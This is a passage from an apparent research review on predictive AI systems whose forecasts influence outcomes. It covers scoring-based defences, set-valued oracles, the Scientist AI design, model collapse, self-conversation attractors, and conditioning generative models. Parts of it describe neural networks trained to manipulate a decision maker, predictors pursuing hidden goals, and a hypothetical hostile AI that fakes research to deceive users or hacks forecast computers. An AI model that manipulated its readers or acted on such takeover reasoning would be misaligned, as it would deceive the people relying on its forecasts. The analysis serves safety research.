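The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson's example is a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about individual dishes. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy lunch at a certain restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there, which would help make the forecast true. Longer lists are manageable because the decision maker can repeatedly split the actions into two groups and ask which is better. This takes about 20 rounds for a million actions. Predictors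 have no reason to distort their answers in an early round to get easier questions later, since their expected score in every round is zero.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions. The training deliberately rewarded them for influencing a simulated decision maker. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the decision maker's benefit stopped growing. Networks that competed kept improving on both measures.

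One version of the competition set a network against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The two scores were equal for every action, so changing the decision couldn't improve the difference between them, and the training step rewarded only accuracy. Another version obtained two slightly different forecasts from the same network by randomly switching off parts of it. When Hudson applied this to networks that had already learned to manipulate, it removed the behavior faster and more completely than just ending the reward for influence. Hudson acknowledges that the evidence comes only from a toy environment.

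Competition therefore closes the channel through readers if the list includes their possible reactions, and the channel through later questions if the scoring stays zero-sum. It doesn't deal with correlated copies, or with outside models that change the outcome without changing the listed action. It also suits a single decision maker better than a research field, because thousands of people may react to a published forecast and nobody can list every combination of papers they might write.

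### Answers that are sets

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions altogether, because the answer describes a world where it was not read, and anyone reading it is no longer in that world. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why people ask for them, but worries that several forecasts may be self-consistent, which would let a system pursue hidden goals by choosing among them.

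The proposed oracle reports a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C. A reader may narrow the set, for instance by treating "0.2 to 0.4" as "about 0.3", and act on the smaller set. Heitzig therefore requires

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

The oracle reports the smallest set of probabilities that meets two conditions. Every way of narrowing the set must lead to a probability already in it, and every probability in the set must result from some way of narrowing it.

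To find the smallest self-consistent set, the oracle starts with the empty set, which means giving no answer. It adds the probability that would result from giving no answer, called the baseline. It then adds the probability that would result from reporting the baseline, and continues with every subset of the values collected so far. Each round can only add values. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies to operations whose output never shrinks when their input grows, guarantees that a smallest solution exists even if f is discontinuous. Heitzig proves that this solution is never empty and that it reduces to the ordinary forecast when the answer has no influence. It covers the whole range from 0 to 1 only if no narrower set is self-consistent.

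These sets can have many gaps, so Heitzig also considers a version that reports only intervals. The interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there, provided that f is continuous for single forecasts, higher forecasts never lower the actual probability, and reporting a range never produces a reaction outside the range of reactions to its members.

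The table shows the intervals for the worked cases, assuming that people react to ranges in this restrained way. The crowding case doesn't meet the condition about higher forecasts, but its interval is easy to work out directly.

| Case | Counterfactual oracle's answer | Probability once people read it | Smallest self-consistent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.2 to 0.667 |
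| Agreement | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 to 0.45 |
| Crowding | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

A wide interval can leave the reader with little to act on. It isn't a confidence interval, and it doesn't show which of its values are more likely. In the crowding case, researchers learn only that the topic might be nearly empty or nearly full. The interval can also omit forecasts that would come true. In the agreement case, a forecast of 1 is self-consistent, but the interval excludes it because the baseline lies on the other side of the unstable point at 0.5. Heitzig offers another version that includes every self-consistent forecast, but in the agreement case it runs from 0 to 1 and so rules out no possible value.

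In Heitzig's example, a startup's founder and investors all read a forecast of its probability of success. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, and the baseline is 0.4. The smallest set includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. The even-handed version runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and if the founder took that whole range at face value, the probability of success would be about 0.41. The oracle would have to estimate this figure to construct its answer, but it wouldn't report it.

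The rule determines the oracle's answer once f is known, but it doesn't provide f. Heitzig leaves open how an oracle could learn the effects of reports it never makes. The general method also takes a lot of computation, because each round considers every subset of the previous round's set. Starting from one value, the set could grow to 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 values. The oracle can still have influence through all four channels, but the design prevents it from choosing answers for their effects, provided that it estimates f honestly.

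### The Scientist AI

LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit behind the paper by Bengio and colleagues, is developing the Scientist AI, a system meant to predict the effects of its answers accurately without choosing answers to bring those effects about. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call the main requirement consequence invariance, which means that training must give the predictor no information about whether its answers led to good or bad results.

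The predictor must still be able to answer questions about its own influence. During training, developers would ask it for the probability of an event if it output q, for many values of q, which amounts to asking for the response map. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem. As with Heitzig's oracle, developers can observe an outcome only for the answer that people actually received.

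Bengio and colleagues describe training a component called the Predictor on a fixed dataset and leaving the release of its answers to separate code, the Scaffold. Developers must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, or choose between versions of it based on how each version's forecasts turned out in use. They can add later events to the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

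The Predictor treats a released answer as something set from outside. Supposing that it has announced 0.9 may change its beliefs about the future, but not about the past. This prevents the stock-trading model's mistake of treating its own "buy" as evidence about the price. The Scaffold then looks for an answer q that satisfies

q = the Predictor's probability of the event, given that the system announces q.

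If no answer meets the fixed-point condition, the Scaffold can release one that comes close. If several do, it chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the answer with the lower risk of harm. It can also withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk.

The choice of criterion can matter a lot. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all consistent. A Scaffold that minimised harm would announce 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the prediction that commits the least about the future. The natural choice would then be 0.6, the most uncertain of the three, and a newspaper that followed the suggestion would announce that a run was more likely than not. If the probability without a forecast were 0.3, Heitzig's interval would run from 0.1 to 0.3. Heitzig presents the set-valued rule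 as a possible criterion for the Scaffold, but notes that the Scaffold releases only one answer. As the Scaffold gets more discretion, its written criteria determine more of what happens, though people can at least read them.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If one in a million were dangerous and training could raise that at most a hundredfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten thousand. These figures are hypothetical, and the paper gives no measured ones. The bound follows easily from the definitions, but it is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues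 argue that they are, because serious harm would need many coordinated errors and training contains no signal that favours such errors. They present this as a plausible argument, not a proof.

Consequence-invariant training removes any direct reward for influence through readers, copies, other models or later questions. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to sustain a plan across them. In use, the system deliberately accounts for readers' reactions, but it accounts for other predictors much less completely.

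### When other predictors repeat the answer

Erasing an answer doesn't stop another model from working out what it was. Suppose that a second model, run by someone else, correctly guesses the oracle's erased forecast half the time and publishes it. The rest of the time it publishes nothing. In the adoption case, if researchers treat the guess like the original forecast, the probability of adoption after an erasure is

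0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.4q) = 0.3 + 0.2q.

The outcome depends on q again, although nobody has read the oracle's answer. The only consistent forecast is now 0.375 instead of 0.2. An oracle that treated the guess as already settled would give that forecast. An oracle that considered how the guess varies with its answer would get a lower squared error by announcing 0.333, which would make the actual probability 0.367. If the second model always guessed correctly, the response map would be the same as the original and erasure would have no effect.

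*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also warns that the safety of counterfactual oracles depends on how several of them interact. One response is to erase every predictor's answer at once, but that requires control over all of them, and competing companies are unlikely to agree to it. Putting the models in ordered groups, so that each group learns only from earlier ones, has the same limitation.

The effect is small when answers are hard to guess. If the second model guessed correctly only one time in ten, the consistent forecast would be 0.229, close to the original 0.2. But accurate predictors trained on similar data should often agree, so a good oracle's answers may be among the easiest to guess.

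Consequence-invariant training offers a partial answer, because the dataset is fixed before either model gives its forecast, so neither can be rewarded for influencing the other. It doesn't determine what two such models should forecast when each has to predict the other's forecast. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave the question of how several interact to future work.

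## What happens when real models are fed their own output

Developers train models on web text partly generated by other models, and programs built from language models exchange long series of messages. Experimenters have reproduced both situations by training models on generated text and by letting two copies of a model talk to each other.

These experiments measure drift when each round starts from the output of the last, much as each level of a nested simulation applies the response map once more. They can show whether the process settles, where it settles, and how much that depends on the starting point. No model in them has to reason about its copies or choose among fixed points, so the experiments can't show whether a predictor would work out the end point in advance and announce it. Sampling errors, human choices and habits from training can all produce drift without such reasoning.

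### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 1 per cent of the documents in a large collection mention a rare disease. A model trains on 100 documents chosen at random from the collection and learns exactly the frequencies it sees. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, the model gives the disease a probability of zero. The next model trains only on 100 documents generated by the first, so it can't mention the disease either.

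A chain of models that keeps the disease at first may still lose it later. The chance that a chain has lost it is about 53 per cent after two generations, 73 per cent after five and 84 per cent after ten. The average share across all chains stays at 1 per cent because the disease becomes more common in the chains that keep it, reaching about 6 per cent of their documents after ten generations. Common subjects last much longer, because a subject found in half the documents is almost certain to appear in a sample of 100.

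If a share p of the documents has a feature, then p(1 − p) measures how mixed the documents are. Its expected value falls by 1 per cent per generation when each model trains on 100 samples, and by a millionth when each trains on a million. In the long run, p reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. Treutlein's model that trains on its own sampled token drifts to certainty for the same reason.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error in real training besides the statistical sampling error described above. The model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model.

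### The 2024 result and the reply to it

"Model collapse" is the decline in generative models as each generation is trained on more output from earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in their 2024 *Nature* paper, "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data". According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed, and they called these defects irreversible.

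In their basic set-up, each model trained only on text from the previous one. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) describes this "replace" arrangement as interesting but impractical, since developers have little reason to discard their original data. Published lists of training data for early Llama, GPT and Phi models show that developers reused some datasets from one version to the next. Most developers stopped publishing such details after 2023.

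The main response to the collapse result is to keep the original data and add the generated data to it, which is called "accumulate". Its effect is easy to calculate when the model estimates only an average. The calculation uses the error variance from the first sample as its unit and assumes that every generation produces a new sample of the same size.

- **Replace:** each new sample adds one unit, so the variance after n generations is n.
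- **Accumulate:** the nth sample is only 1/n of the data, so it shifts the estimate by 1/n of its own error and adds 1/n² of a unit. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

After ten generations, the variance is 10 units if each generation's data replaces the previous data and 1.55 units if the data accumulates, although only a tenth of the accumulated data is real by then. Vu and colleagues report that Dey and Donoho (2024) found the same limit of π²/6 for a much wider class of models.

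Accumulation limits the damage but does not remove it. In this example, the variance ends up 64 per cent higher than if the developers had used only the first sample. Part of the later dispute seems to be about whether such a limited loss counts as collapse.

### Where the dispute stands

Theorists largely agree about the extreme cases. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports that training entirely on a model's own output leads to severe collapse, and that mixing in clean data reduces the problem for a broad range of statistical methods. Researchers have recently studied when such mixtures are safe. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), Barzilai and Shamir proved that one common estimation method stays reliable with accumulated data, but this stability depends on the initial sample of real data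 continuing to grow.

Much of the earlier theory also assumed that developers could separate real data from generated data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) instead treats both kinds of data alike. It derives a criterion for whether estimates of the mean and spread of a normal distribution collapse. A normal distribution has a single peak and few parameters, so the result doesn't show what mixture of real and generated data would be safe for a language model.

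*Context Collapse* reports the most pessimistic theoretical result, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 per cent generated data can halt a model's improvement. It also reports the objection that many catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training. Both can be true, because a model can stop improving as its dataset grows without getting worse with each generation.

There is less evidence about commercial models. An essay on the creative economy, *Dream machine* (2026), calls the published evidence of collapse in recent releases "mixed". These models are exposed to AI output, and Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had generated up to 40 per cent of the content on popular sites such as Quora. But developers filter their data and change many other things between releases, so it is hard to tell whether training on AI output caused a difference between two versions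 of a product.

When each generation replaces the last, rare cases disappear and the output becomes simpler, in the sense that it leaves less uncertainty. Accumulated error doesn't always have that effect. In the averaging example, the estimate wanders away from the truth without becoming simpler. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a type of model often used to generate images. When these models trained on too little fresh data, their samples gradually became more scattered.

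### Retraining on what people choose

The text that reaches the web isn't a random sample of what models write. People post the answers they like, and developers filter what they collect. Suppose a model writes in style A or style B and people prefer A in 60 per cent of comparisons. Each round, the model writes pairs of answers, people keep the one they prefer, and the developers retrain the model on the answers they kept. If the model used style A with probability p, it now uses it with probability

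p² + 2 × 0.6 × p(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2p².

Starting from 0.5, the probability rises to 0.55 after one round, 0.74 after five and 0.89 after ten. It approaches 1, even though 40 per cent of comparisons still favour B. If half of every training set is original data in which A and B are equally common, the probability instead settles at about 0.55. Keeping the original data therefore limits drift from selection as well as drift from sampling. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) restates a general result in performative prediction that agrees with this. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining approaches a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

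*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides which outputs its model learns from and a public that decides which outputs survive online. The two may have different standards, but both choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, which gives every output a strength for each chooser. An output of strength a is chosen over one of strength b with probability a/(a + b), so strengths of 3 and 2 would produce the 60 per cent preference above.

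The process ends in what Falahati and colleagues call consensus collapse, compromise on shared optima, or asymmetric refinement, depending on how far the two sets of preferences agree. They also prove that no selection process of this kind can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting point. Selection can thus favour outcomes with little uncertainty, but it does so because the choosers prefer them, unlike a predictor that chooses an outcome because it is easy to forecast.

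*The Narcissus Hypothesis* (Cadei and Internò, 2025) looked for signs of selection in released models. Cadei and Internò collected published personality-test results for 31 models and combined them into a score from 0 to 1 for socially desirable answers. The score rose by about 0.047 a year, mainly because newer models appeared more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic. They suggest that retraining on conversations with earlier models contributes to the trend. But companies also reward agreeable answers directly in post-training, which could produce the same rise without any feedback through the data, and the study can't separate the two causes.

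### Models that train on one another

Vu and colleagues studied several models whose output goes into a common pool. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one on science questions and the other on school mathematics, and both on a shared set of books. In each later generation, both models completed prompts from their own subject, and both could train on the pooled results. The science model therefore trained on generated mathematics but never on the original problems.

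The table shows each model's loss before and after 15 generations, and the share of generated data in each new training set. Lower loss is better.

| Generated data | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 to 2.9 | 1.2 to 1.2 | 2.0 to 2.5 | 3.7 to 4.2 |
| Half | 2.8 to 2.9 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 2.0 to 1.4 | 3.7 to 3.0 |
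| All | 2.8 to 3.0 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 2.0 to 1.8 | 3.7 to 3.0 |

When half the training data was generated, each model got much better at the other's subject and stayed about as good at its own. When all of it was generated, the maths model got noticeably worse at maths. Generated text can evidently give a model information it lacks, but not if the model trains only on its own samples.

The two models' answers also grew more alike when half the data was generated. Vu and colleagues converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the two models' lists were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science prompts and from 0.88 to 0.93 on maths prompts. With no generated data, it fell slightly on science and further on maths.

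The models became more like one another, but each model's own output may not have become more predictable. The result is only loosely relevant to the worry that similar predictors could guess one another's sealed answers, because the experiment measured similarity of meaning rather than agreement between forecasts. The models were also small, and the data added in each generation contained no new human writing.

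### Retelling without retraining

Drift can occur without any change to a model's weights. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) describe a 2025 experiment in which Wang and colleagues had a model paraphrase a passage, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output. The text settled into a cycle of two versions, with the model turning each into the other. Wang and colleagues attributed the cycle to the way next-token prediction reinforces itself.

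This resembles the alternating forecasts in the crowding case. Once the cycle begins, the next version is easy to predict, but neither version is a fixed point, and both may be as long as the original passage. So the result supports the claim that output becomes simple in the sense of less uncertain, but gives no reason to expect it to be short or plain.

According to Ko and Geiping, Tacheny (2026) used prompts to negate the text instead of paraphrasing it, and found that the wording of the prompt strongly influenced whether successive versions converged or kept changing in new ways. Both studies used one model on one task. If different models passed on a story in turn, the result would also depend on how each model tends to change it.

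Memorisation may also affect which text survives many rounds of retelling. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) uses repeated regeneration to investigate whether a passage was in a model's training data, based on the idea that memorised text may persist across rounds while generic text drifts. If so, a retelling chain could preserve a long, intricate passage simply because the model had memorised it.

### Two copies in conversation

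In May 2025, Anthropic published the best-known result on conversations between copies of a model. The result is in the system card for its Claude Opus 4 model, a document describing tests of the model. Anthropic connected two copies, gave them no task, and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, and many contained Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it hadn't intentionally trained for it. Kyle Fish,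 who set up the experiments, said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations had followed the same path.

Ko and Geiping apply a figure of over 90 per cent to the whole progression, but Anthropic gave a percentage only for the discussions of consciousness and said "most" for the later themes of unity. The end state depended on making the copies continue. When they could stop, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks but without the emoji or the silence. In automated tests that gave the model a task or role, including harmful ones, about 13 per cent of interactions still reached the end state within 50 turns.

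One explanation, which Ko and Geiping attribute to Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. Suppose, with invented figures, that spiritual language makes up 1 per cent of the first message and each reply multiplies that share by 1.1. The share is still under 4 per cent after 14 further messages but over half after 42. No single reply would look unusual, and a short conversation would end before anyone noticed the trend.

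Later work found the same state in other companies' models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested seven models, running five 60-message conversations between copies of each model, starting from an open-ended prompt. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the stages of each conversation into six phases and counted the last two phases as the bliss state. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached it within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

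Excluding Haiku, which declined the questionnaires used in the rest of the study, 21 of the 30 conversations reached the state. At least one of these came from Grok or GPT-4.1 nano, because the other four models had only 20 conversations between them. Five conversations per model are too few to estimate each model's rate precisely, and the judge was also one of the models under test.

Newer Claude models tend to settle on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports on 200 conversations for each of several models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent). Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether its behaviour was a performance (about 46 per cent), and Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (about 50 per cent). The lower figure for Opus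 4 is consistent with the earlier result, since a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, and that 55 per cent of its conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation instead of bliss or strings of emoji.

Ko and Geiping found differences between models even when the copies had a set topic to discuss. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, usually with one copy arguing for the motion and one against. Each model's debates began in a similar place and moved towards an end region specific to that model. Repeated runs, and runs without assigned sides, gave similar results.

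Their numerical test of how far apart these regions lie is weaker than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final answers by the spread within one model's answers, and treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance includes the spread within both models' answers, so the score can't fall below 1, and two models with identical regions would score 2. Four of the eight scores were below 2, so the repeated runs are better evidence than the scores.

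When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the distance between the models' final answers was on average 23.6 per cent smaller than when each model debated itself. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Opinions didn't generally become more extreme. Copies of the same model that weren't assigned sides settled at a level of support typical of that model, which counts against the idea that conversation amplifies every initial leaning.

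The bliss state fits all three meanings of "simple" better than anything else measured so far. A message of one repeated symbol is short to describe and easy to predict, and conversations that reached the state stayed in it. Yet some models rarely reach it, and newer ones often settle into a longer, coherent loop. Conversations between copies thus lead to stable states more reliably than to simple content, and the end point seems to depend on how developers trained the model.

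The state isn't obviously harmful, either. Most of the models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested answered dangerous requests safely more often after a conversation, and the gain was larger when the conversation ended in bliss. But the conversations that ended in bliss came mostly from different models than the rest, and for DeepSeek a dialogue about arithmetic also increased safe answers.

### How writing about AI shapes later models

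A slower loop involves what people write about AI. Stories, news reports and safety research describe AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and developers train new models on this text. If a developer prompts one of these models to act as an AI assistant, the model may predict that the assistant will behave as AI systems do in its training data, so a warning could help bring about the behaviour it describes.

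Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added generated documents (about 1 per cent of the total) about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in the documents for one model and the aligned action in those for the other.

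They then gave each model short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. For 2,671 "matched" questions, the added documents described similar situations, with almost 3,000 documents of each kind per question. Another 1,503 "held-out" questions had no such documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before post-training.

| Training data | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
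|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| More text about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| More text about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

Text about aligned AI had a large effect, including on the held-out questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular scenarios. The effect persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on more text about aligned AI gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout.

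The evidence that warnings make models worse is weaker. Extra text about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 45 to 51 per cent on the matched questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the rise might partly reflect less consistent choices rather than a stronger tendency towards misalignment. After post-training, this model gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate, which suggests that ordinary text about AI has some harmful influence, but it also left the model with much less information about such situations.

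Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is much simpler than carrying out a long task. They trained each version only once because of the cost, their models were far less capable than the strongest available, and their post-training left out several methods that leading companies use.

The study also measured only how text about AI changes a model, not how the model's behaviour changes what people write next. Whether the loop settles or keeps growing depends on both. Novelists and safety researchers often write about imagined future systems, so better behaviour by today's models might change their writing only slightly. News reports and user reviews would probably change more. The models moved towards the behaviour described in the added documents, much further in one direction than in the other, and nothing in the results favours "simple" outcomes in any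 of the three senses.

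## Conditioning on who uses the model

The obvious way to avoid recursive use is to condition the model on a world in which nobody queries it. A user might prompt it with a news report of a worldwide ban on generative models, or with five years of papers whose authors never used one. If the simulated researchers never ask for a forecast, the model doesn't have to supply one, and the chain of nested simulations never starts.

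But the request is also evidence about the world it describes. People normally use useful tools, so if a research field ignores a powerful predictor for five years, there is probably a reason, and an accurate forecast has to take it into account. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the most likely reason is that a hostile AI has already taken over. As AI improves, it becomes a better explanation for anything that people rarely do. In their chess example, an exceptionally strong game probably came from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a machine by 2022.

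### The hidden hostile AI

James Lucassen, who wrote *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* under Hubinger's mentorship, explains why the hidden hostile AI might arrange what people in its world observe. The AI knows that people in other possible worlds, where it doesn't exist, may ask a predictor to simulate a world that spent a thousand years on alignment research, so it fakes such research in its own world. If the predictor outputs the fake research, those people may build an AI from the instructions in it. Faking the research takes little effort for an AI that already controls everything.

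The predictor only has to give this story some probability. Its training data doesn't have to contain any hostile AI, and it doesn't have to be as capable as the AI whose writing it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing his best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. Trusting him would be unwise, even though he is only human. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish Lucassen's working assumption that a single such output is fatal. A predictor no cleverer than its readers would try to deceive them only as well as a human could, and reviewers would sometimes catch it.

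### How an unlikely request changes the odds

Let h be the probability that the predictor gives to a hidden hostile AI before it reads the prompt. Let x be the probability that the observations in the prompt would occur in an ordinary world, one without such an AI. If the AI can produce any observation and would certainly produce these, Bayes' rule gives

P(hostile AI | request) = h / (h + (1 − h)x).

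The table illustrates this with an invented prior of h = 0.001.

| Probability of the request in an ordinary world | Probability of a hostile AI, given the request |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0005 | 67% |
| 0.0001 | 91% |

If a hostile AI would be certain to make a particular request, and the request has probability x in an ordinary world, then seeing it multiplies the odds of a hostile AI by 1/x. For example, if an ordinary world is initially 999 times more likely than one with a hostile AI, a request with x = 0.0005 multiplies the odds of a hostile AI by 2,000, making that world about twice as likely as an ordinary one.

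The same formula limits how unlikely a safe request can be. To keep the probability of a hostile AI at or below r, the user needs

x ≥ h(1 − r) / ((1 − h)r),

which is roughly h/r when both are small. With the same prior, a user who accepts a 50 per cent risk can ask for something with a probability of about 0.001. One who accepts only a 1 per cent risk has to ask for something that would happen in about one ordinary world in ten. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at about h, below which the predictor should be expected to forecast the hostile AI's output. A cautious user would have to stop much sooner.

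Lucassen derives a lower limit for the probability of a request from what the user could achieve without the model. The limit is the odds of a hostile AI multiplied by the odds that the user's alternative plan succeeds. If the alternative has a 10 per cent chance of success, the limit is about 0.0001. If it has a 90 per cent chance, the limit is about 0.009. Lucassen advises staying well above this limit, because approaching it would require extraordinary confidence in these estimates.

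In both versions, x is the joint probability of everything in the prompt. If two unrelated observations each have probability 0.1, their joint probability is 0.01, so adding realistic detail to a prompt can make it more dangerous. Lucassen recommends the broadest request that would still produce the desired result.

The model also conditions using its own probabilities, which may differ from the user's. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that understands international politics well enough to consider a nuclear war extremely unlikely. A user who thought a war fairly likely might condition on one without realising how unlikely the model considered it. The user could first ask the model for its probabilities, but Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for alternative versions of the present than for future events.

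### Asking for a world with less AI

A user could instead condition on an event that would explain why nobody queries the model. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown of international supply chains, or a collapse in funding for AI. They also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work. Such events would also make it harder for anyone to build a hostile AI during the forecast period.

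Whether this helps depends on how unlikely the event is. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone builds a hostile AI in the next five years, and a chip shortage would reduce this to 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that there is the same 0.001 chance that a hostile AI already exists, in which case it would fake news of the shortage. Without conditioning on the shortage, the total risk is about 5.1 per cent. If the shortage has a probability of 0.1, conditioning on it reduces the total to about 1.5 per cent. If its probability is only 0.02, the total is about 5.2 per cent, because the greater risk from an existing AI outweighs the benefit.

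No request about the future can reduce the chance that a hostile AI exists already. Hubinger and colleagues think this chance could be quite high by the time anyone has a sufficiently powerful predictor, if only because the predictor would have limited information about what other AI companies had built. They also point out that forecasts of the future are fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to arise anyway, but dangerous if they are likely. The method therefore works mainly where it is least needed, unless someone finds a way round this problem.

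### Whether the AI must guess the request

All these figures are based on the assumption that the hostile AI produces exactly the observations in the prompt. Jermyn noted in a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* that much depends on this assumption. If the AI has to guess the request and guesses correctly with probability p, the odds of a hostile AI are multiplied by p/x instead of 1/x. For a request with probability 0.0005, a 1 per cent chance of guessing correctly reduces the final probability of a hostile AI from 67 per cent to about 2 per cent. Jermyn suggested that users could prepare ten equally good requests and choose one at random, so that the AI would guess correctly at most one time in ten.

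Lucassen replied with an example in which four helpful events are mutually exclusive and each has a probability of 1/8 in an ordinary world. The user picks one at random, and the AI guesses it with probability 1/4, so the odds of a hostile AI double. But the user could instead have asked for any one of the four. That request has a probability of 1/2 in an ordinary world, so it also doubles the odds, with the same benefit. Choosing at random therefore has no advantage over the broader request. Jermyn accepted this, though Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on the idea.

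p could also be small because most hostile AIs might not try to influence predictors in other worlds, a possibility the reply doesn't cover. Hubinger and colleagues agree that many wouldn't, and that the limit on x would then fall in proportion. If only one hostile AI in a hundred tried, the 67 per cent would again fall to about 2 per cent. The argument therefore depends crucially on how much an AI would care about worlds where it doesn't exist, which is also the hardest part to estimate.

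### Putting future research into the present

Jermyn's warning against repeatedly importing future research follows from the same formula. If the chance that five years of research would appear overnight in an ordinary world is 0.0001, a prompt that presents that research as existing today makes a hostile AI 91 per cent likely before the model starts to forecast the next five years.

Hubinger and colleagues note that further rounds can't raise the odds indefinitely, because the predictor would eventually infer, correctly, that the research came from a predictor like itself. This doesn't reassure the researchers, because the model might predict that the most likely predictor of that kind is misaligned.

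Separate forecasts are safer. Suppose a user wants two unrelated results, each with a probability of 0.01. If one prompt describes both, their joint probability is 0.0001, and a hostile AI is again 91 per cent likely. If each result has its own prompt, a hostile AI is 9 per cent likely per prompt, and the chance that neither forecast involves one is about 83 per cent. The user then has to combine the results without returning them to the model, so this works only for research that divides into independent parts.

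The risk still grows with the number of forecasts if each has an independent chance of involving a hostile AI. If that chance is 1 per cent, a hundred forecasts have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that involves a hostile AI. But a predictor might have enough information to settle whether hostile AIs are common in the period it is forecasting, even if its users don't. In that case either all the forecasts would be affected or none would, so making a hundred would be no riskier than making one. Lucassen adds that a hostile AI could hide its traces to keep the predictor uncertain, which would make the forecasts vary and put users who made many of them at greater risk.

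Hubinger and colleagues also consider running many similar forecasts and taking a majority vote. This would prevent one bad forecast from deciding the answer, but producing that forecast might itself do harm, for example if the model predicted that the AI would try to hack the computers running the forecast.

### Predicting only the past

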